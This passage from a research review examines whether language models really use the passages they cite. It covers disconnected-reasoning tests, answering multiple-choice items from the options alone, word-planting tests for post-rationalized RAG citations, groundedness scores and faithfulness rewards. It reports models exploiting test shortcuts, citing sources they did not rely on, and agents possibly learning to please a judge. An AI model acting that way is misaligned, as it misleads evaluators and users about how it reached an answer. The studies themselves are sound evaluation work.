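The test shows what a model can do with one fact missing, which may differ from what it does when it has both. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is unfair to a model that already knows the missing fact, because it may combine that knowledge with the remaining text. This matters much more now than in 2020, because almost any current model could supply "Wind is used for producing electricity" from memory if researchers deleted it from the wind example. The test would count this as disconnected reasoning even if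 the model had connected the two facts properly.

Having a model write out its path through the passages reduces the problem only slightly. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu, 2023) compared models that give only an answer with models that first list the passages and facts leading to it. On the disconnected-reasoning test, where lower scores are better, listing the path reduced the larger model's score from 53.5 to 48.8. Adding information about links between the passages reduced it to 45.7.

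One question asks which creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964. The intended path goes from an article about Bigfoot to one about the Dewey Lake Monster, also known as the Michigan Bigfoot. One model gave the right answer but started its path at Chessie, an unrelated sea monster. Because the model displayed its path, a careful reader could at least see that the path was wrong.

A better remedy may be to write questions that are harder to answer by a shortcut. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes how to build multi-hop questions by chaining simple ones, so that answering one requires the answer to another, and then selecting those that need connected reasoning. The science datasets have had fewer such safeguards. In the QASC check described earlier, 11 of 50 questions did not need both intended facts.

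### Answering from the options alone

Models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, a shortcut that HotpotQA lacks. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the answer options without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, including some with ARC-Challenge, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter.

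The researchers tested for memorization by giving the models each question with four identical options, four blank options or no options. Only a model that had memorized the letter of the answer could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. Simple memorization of letters is therefore unlikely, but a model might still have recognized a set of options from its training data and remembered the text of the right one.

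Newer models do better when given only the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 ARC questions, and all scored well above chance without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7%. If it guessed evenly among four options when it couldn't identify the answer, it identified the answer to about 41% of the questions, since (0.557 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.41. The models still did much better with the question, so the options can't account for all of their accuracy on ARC.

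To learn how the models managed this, the 2025 study sorted 180 of their reasoning texts by strategy. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, or guessed the missing question and answered that. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

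Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a flaw, because working out the question from its options takes some knowledge of science. Their evidence comes partly from the models' reasoning texts, which may not reflect how the models chose their answers. The texts passed three checks. In one, another model predicted the answer from the text with more than 90% accuracy, but a text written to justify an answer already chosen would pass that check too.

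A shallow strategy can produce an answer that is easy to explain well. One multiple-choice question is about which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model wrongly chose the bottle. If a model that sees the question also picked the engine for being the odd one out, it could still cite a passage about burning fuel releasing heat, and the explanation would not reveal the shortcut.

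*BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit that has three language models answer each question from its options alone and uses a majority vote to flag shortcuts. When given the full question, models were slightly less accurate on flagged items than on others, but much more accurate on items they could answer from the options by any strategy. This fits the finding that models often succeed without the question for reasons other than shortcuts, since an easy question may also be easy to guess from its options.

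The problem extends beyond school science. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 34% accuracy from the options alone on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where guessing would give 10%. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks and finds that large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they answered in their own words. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance on other tasks when the models had to finish reasoning before seeing the options.

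That suggests having a system retrieve facts and reason before it sees the options. Many science solvers would need a redesign to do this, because their search queries combine the question with each option. The option then helps select the facts that the system presents as reasons for choosing it.

### Testing for post-rationalized citations

Some systems write an answer first and then search for passages that support it, so their citations are post-rationalized by design. Other systems take the retrieved passages as input and write the answer and citations together, but they may not have used the passages they cite.

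*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions for a citation to be faithful in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model writes its answer with retrieved text in its input. The cited passage must be among those the model retrieved, support the statement, and have had a causal effect on the statement.

The second condition is too strict for some purposes. It would exclude a citation of the fact about erosion, even though that fact led a solver to answer "erosion prevention".

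In their example of a post-rationalized citation, a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It answers "Berlin", then cites a retrieved passage that supports the answer. The citation is correct, but the model did not use the passage to produce the answer. Such a model might even cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

To find out how easily word matching attracts citations, Wallat and colleagues ran this test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its makers trained to cite sources:

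1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and marks which phrases come from which passage.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The questions came from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random. The rate was 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the original phrase appeared again.

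In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reproduced the test on smaller models and added a control that the original lacked. A model might cite a passage even without the planted phrase, so they ran the same input without it and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(cites the passage | phrase not planted)

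The researchers sampled about 500 questions from each of four datasets. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web pages. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, the researchers took the four consecutive words with the most characters and planted them in a passage. They counted a success only if the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage.

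In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

The table gives the attributable rate for this model in percentage points.

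| Where the words were planted | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage it had not cited | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| A passage from another question | 10.8 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| A passage it had cited for another sentence | 13.0 | 13.0 | 19.7 | 10.6 |

The first row is the study's main result. Its control rate must be zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model always gives the same output for the same input. The results in the third row are uncertain for every dataset except RAGTruth, because the others had few suitable questions.

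The control mattered most under a looser count, which treated any citation of the altered passage in the answer as a success. For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer, the rate was 79% to 90% with planted words and 100% without them, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited. High rates under this count therefore don't show that the planted words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations of the particular phrase, so this problem may not affect their 55%.

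Khan and Bhuyan summarise their result as about one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. All three rates are far below the 57% in the original test. One likely reason is that Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase in that test, so it could add the altered passage and keep its original citation. The newer test allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original source.

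### What a moved citation means

The rate measures how often a citation moves when someone deliberately adds matching words. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower.

The test could undercount post-rationalized citations because a model that matches passages to its answer carefully can still pass. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" from memory and then finds the passage that best supports this answer. Adding a few words to another passage won't change the citation, even though the cited passage played no part in the answer.

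The rate could be too high, because the altered passage does contain the planted words, and a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite any passage that contains the words of its answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked the flagged cases by hand. The citation is hard to justify this way in the Batman case, because "Heath Ledger plays the" does not state which part he plays.

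Wallat and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by changing the relevant information in the cited passage. If the passage now names Bonn as the capital, a model that relied on it should change its answer or cite a different source. A model that still answers "Berlin" and cites the altered passage has cited it unfaithfully. But a change to "Bonn" shows only that the model will follow a passage that contradicts its memory. It may not have needed the original passage, which agreed with what it knew.

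### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to search and reason, using reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, also steps in its search. Because all three agents started from the same model, differences in their citations should come from this training.

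None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model. With the words planted in an uncited passage, the rates for Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant. R-Search had a higher rate than the original model on all four sets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%). The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points but could easily have missed a smaller one.

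This is to be expected, since an agent earned the same reward for a correct answer whether its citation was right or wrong. However, the agents could not search during the test. Each received five fixed passages and had to answer in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own passages.

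### When "faithfulness" means groundedness

Many developers would measure the faithfulness of these citations with a toolkit such as RAGAs, which checks whether the retrieved text supports the system's answer. Scores of this kind usually come from splitting the answer into separate statements and having a language model or an entailment classifier check each one against the text:

groundedness = (number of supported statements) / (total number of statements)

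If an answer contains four statements and the retrieved text supports three of them, its groundedness is 75%. Some tools check each statement against the passage it cites instead of the whole retrieved text.

The answer about Berlin contains one statement, and the cited passage supports it, so its groundedness is 1/1, or 100%. The score would be the same whether the model took the answer from the passage or from its training. In the wind example, if a model picks "electricity production" because of the word "harnessed" and then restates the two retrieved facts about wind, both statements have support and the score is again 100%.

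A faithful explanation can score lower on groundedness. Suppose another model explains that heating air makes wind, that wind causes erosion, and that heating air can therefore be used to prevent erosion. If the model reached its answer this way, the explanation is faithful. But the retrieved text supports only the first two of the three statements, so the explanation's groundedness is 67%.

Checking an answer against all the retrieved text can also miss a wrong citation. In the Batman case, the citation moved to the wrong passage, but the article about Heath Ledger was still in the input and supported the answer, so groundedness would have stayed at 100%.

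Groundedness can still catch invented facts, such as those one baseline produced in the Selection-Inference experiments. It may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the sources support an answer. But if a developer reports the score as "faithfulness", a reader may misread it as showing that the system used those sources.

### Rewarding faithful use of retrieved text

If rewarding correct answers doesn't improve citations, developers can reward the use of sources directly. Two studies did this on general multi-hop questions, and accuracy rose in both, although neither shows that better use of the sources was the reason.

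Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Their method, CRAFT, has the model write a plan, a list of the passages it will use, its reasoning and its answer. The model earns separate rewards for following the format, listing the right passages and answering correctly.

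A fourth reward comes from another language model, which acts as a judge and makes four checks:

- The reasoning follows the plan.
- The reasoning cites only passages on the list.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.
- The cited passages support the claims made about them.

Each cell in the table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, followed by the percentage of outputs that the judge rated faithful overall. All figures are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

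| Version of the model | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| Trained to write only the answer | 50.0 / – | 59.8 / – | 60.3 / – |
| CRAFT without the judge's reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

Liu and colleagues found that full CRAFT was more accurate than training on answers alone at this size. Most of the improvement came from the rewards other than the judge's, together with practice at writing out the reasoning. Adding the judge's reward raised both accuracy and judged faithfulness by less than two points on average. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could not handle the full format and became less accurate.

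The same judge supplied the reward and scored the results, so a model could improve partly by learning what the judge rewards. This is less worrying given that human annotators agreed with the judge on 93% of its checks in a sample of 500 outputs. A more basic limitation is that all four checks apply only to the text. Liu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean consistency and support from the sources, and they don't claim to recover how the model computed its answer.

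The other study, *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), trained a search agent with the same method as Search-R1 and added a small reward for using what it had retrieved. After each search, a judge decided whether the agent's next piece of reasoning took account of the retrieved text and agreed with it. The table shows averages over seven question sets.

| Agent | Exactly correct answers | Reasoning that used the retrieved text |
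|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Extra reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Extra reward phased in later | 44.7% | 69.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning led to better answers, but their results for individual question sets don't fit this well. With the phased-in reward, the share of reasoning that used the retrieved text rose by 17 points on NQ, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, that share rose by half a point and accuracy by 4.2 points.

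Of the two versions with the extra reward, the one that had it from the start used the retrieved text more often but answered slightly fewer questions correctly than the one that got it later. Xu and colleagues suspect that the early reward led the agent to learn to raise its score from the judge instead of exploring better ways to search. As in the CRAFT study, the model that supplied the reward also scored the results.

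Neither training method rewards a model for depending on its sources. A model could earn full marks by answering from memory and writing reasoning that fits the retrieved passages. Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting words during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows them. That would probably make citations harder to manipulate, but a model could avoid the penalty by matching passages to remembered answers more carefully.

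### Whether this carries over to science

The citation and training studies described here all used general questions, answered mostly from Wikipedia, so their exact rates should not be applied to science questions. Even among general questions, Qwen's main rate on RAGTruth was less than a third of its rate on any of the Wikipedia sets, and Khan and Bhuyan could not determine why.

Post-rationalized citations are probably at least as common in school science. Models have already learned most of the material, and in experiments on ARC they often kept their answers when researchers removed or corrupted their reasoning. Textbooks and websites also repeat facts such as people's use of wind to produce electricity many times, so a model that answers from memory will rarely have trouble finding a supporting passage.

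Multi-hop answers are also difficult to cite because they combine facts. For example, the conclusion that heating air unevenly can produce electricity depends on two facts and appears in neither. A system that must end each sentence with one citation, as in the 2026 test, has to leave out one of the facts. A science version of the test should allow both citations and check each separately.

Unlike school science, research papers can report results published after a model's training ended, which could help because the model has to get those results from the retrieved text. For older findings, it may give a conclusion it learned in training and cite whichever paper on the topic the search returned. Several papers often support the same claim, so the citation could be correct even though the model relied on a different paper or on none. Most readers would also find such a mistake harder to spot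 than one about wind or Berlin.

A test on science questions could run each question three ways: with only the options, with the question but no passages, and with everything. The most useful questions are those a model reliably answers correctly only in the third case, because the passages evidently made a difference. Researchers could then remove each cited passage in turn, as in the comprehensiveness test, to see which ones the answer depends on. Few school questions would meet this standard for current models, so the test would need specialist questions or questions about findings too recent for the model to have learned.
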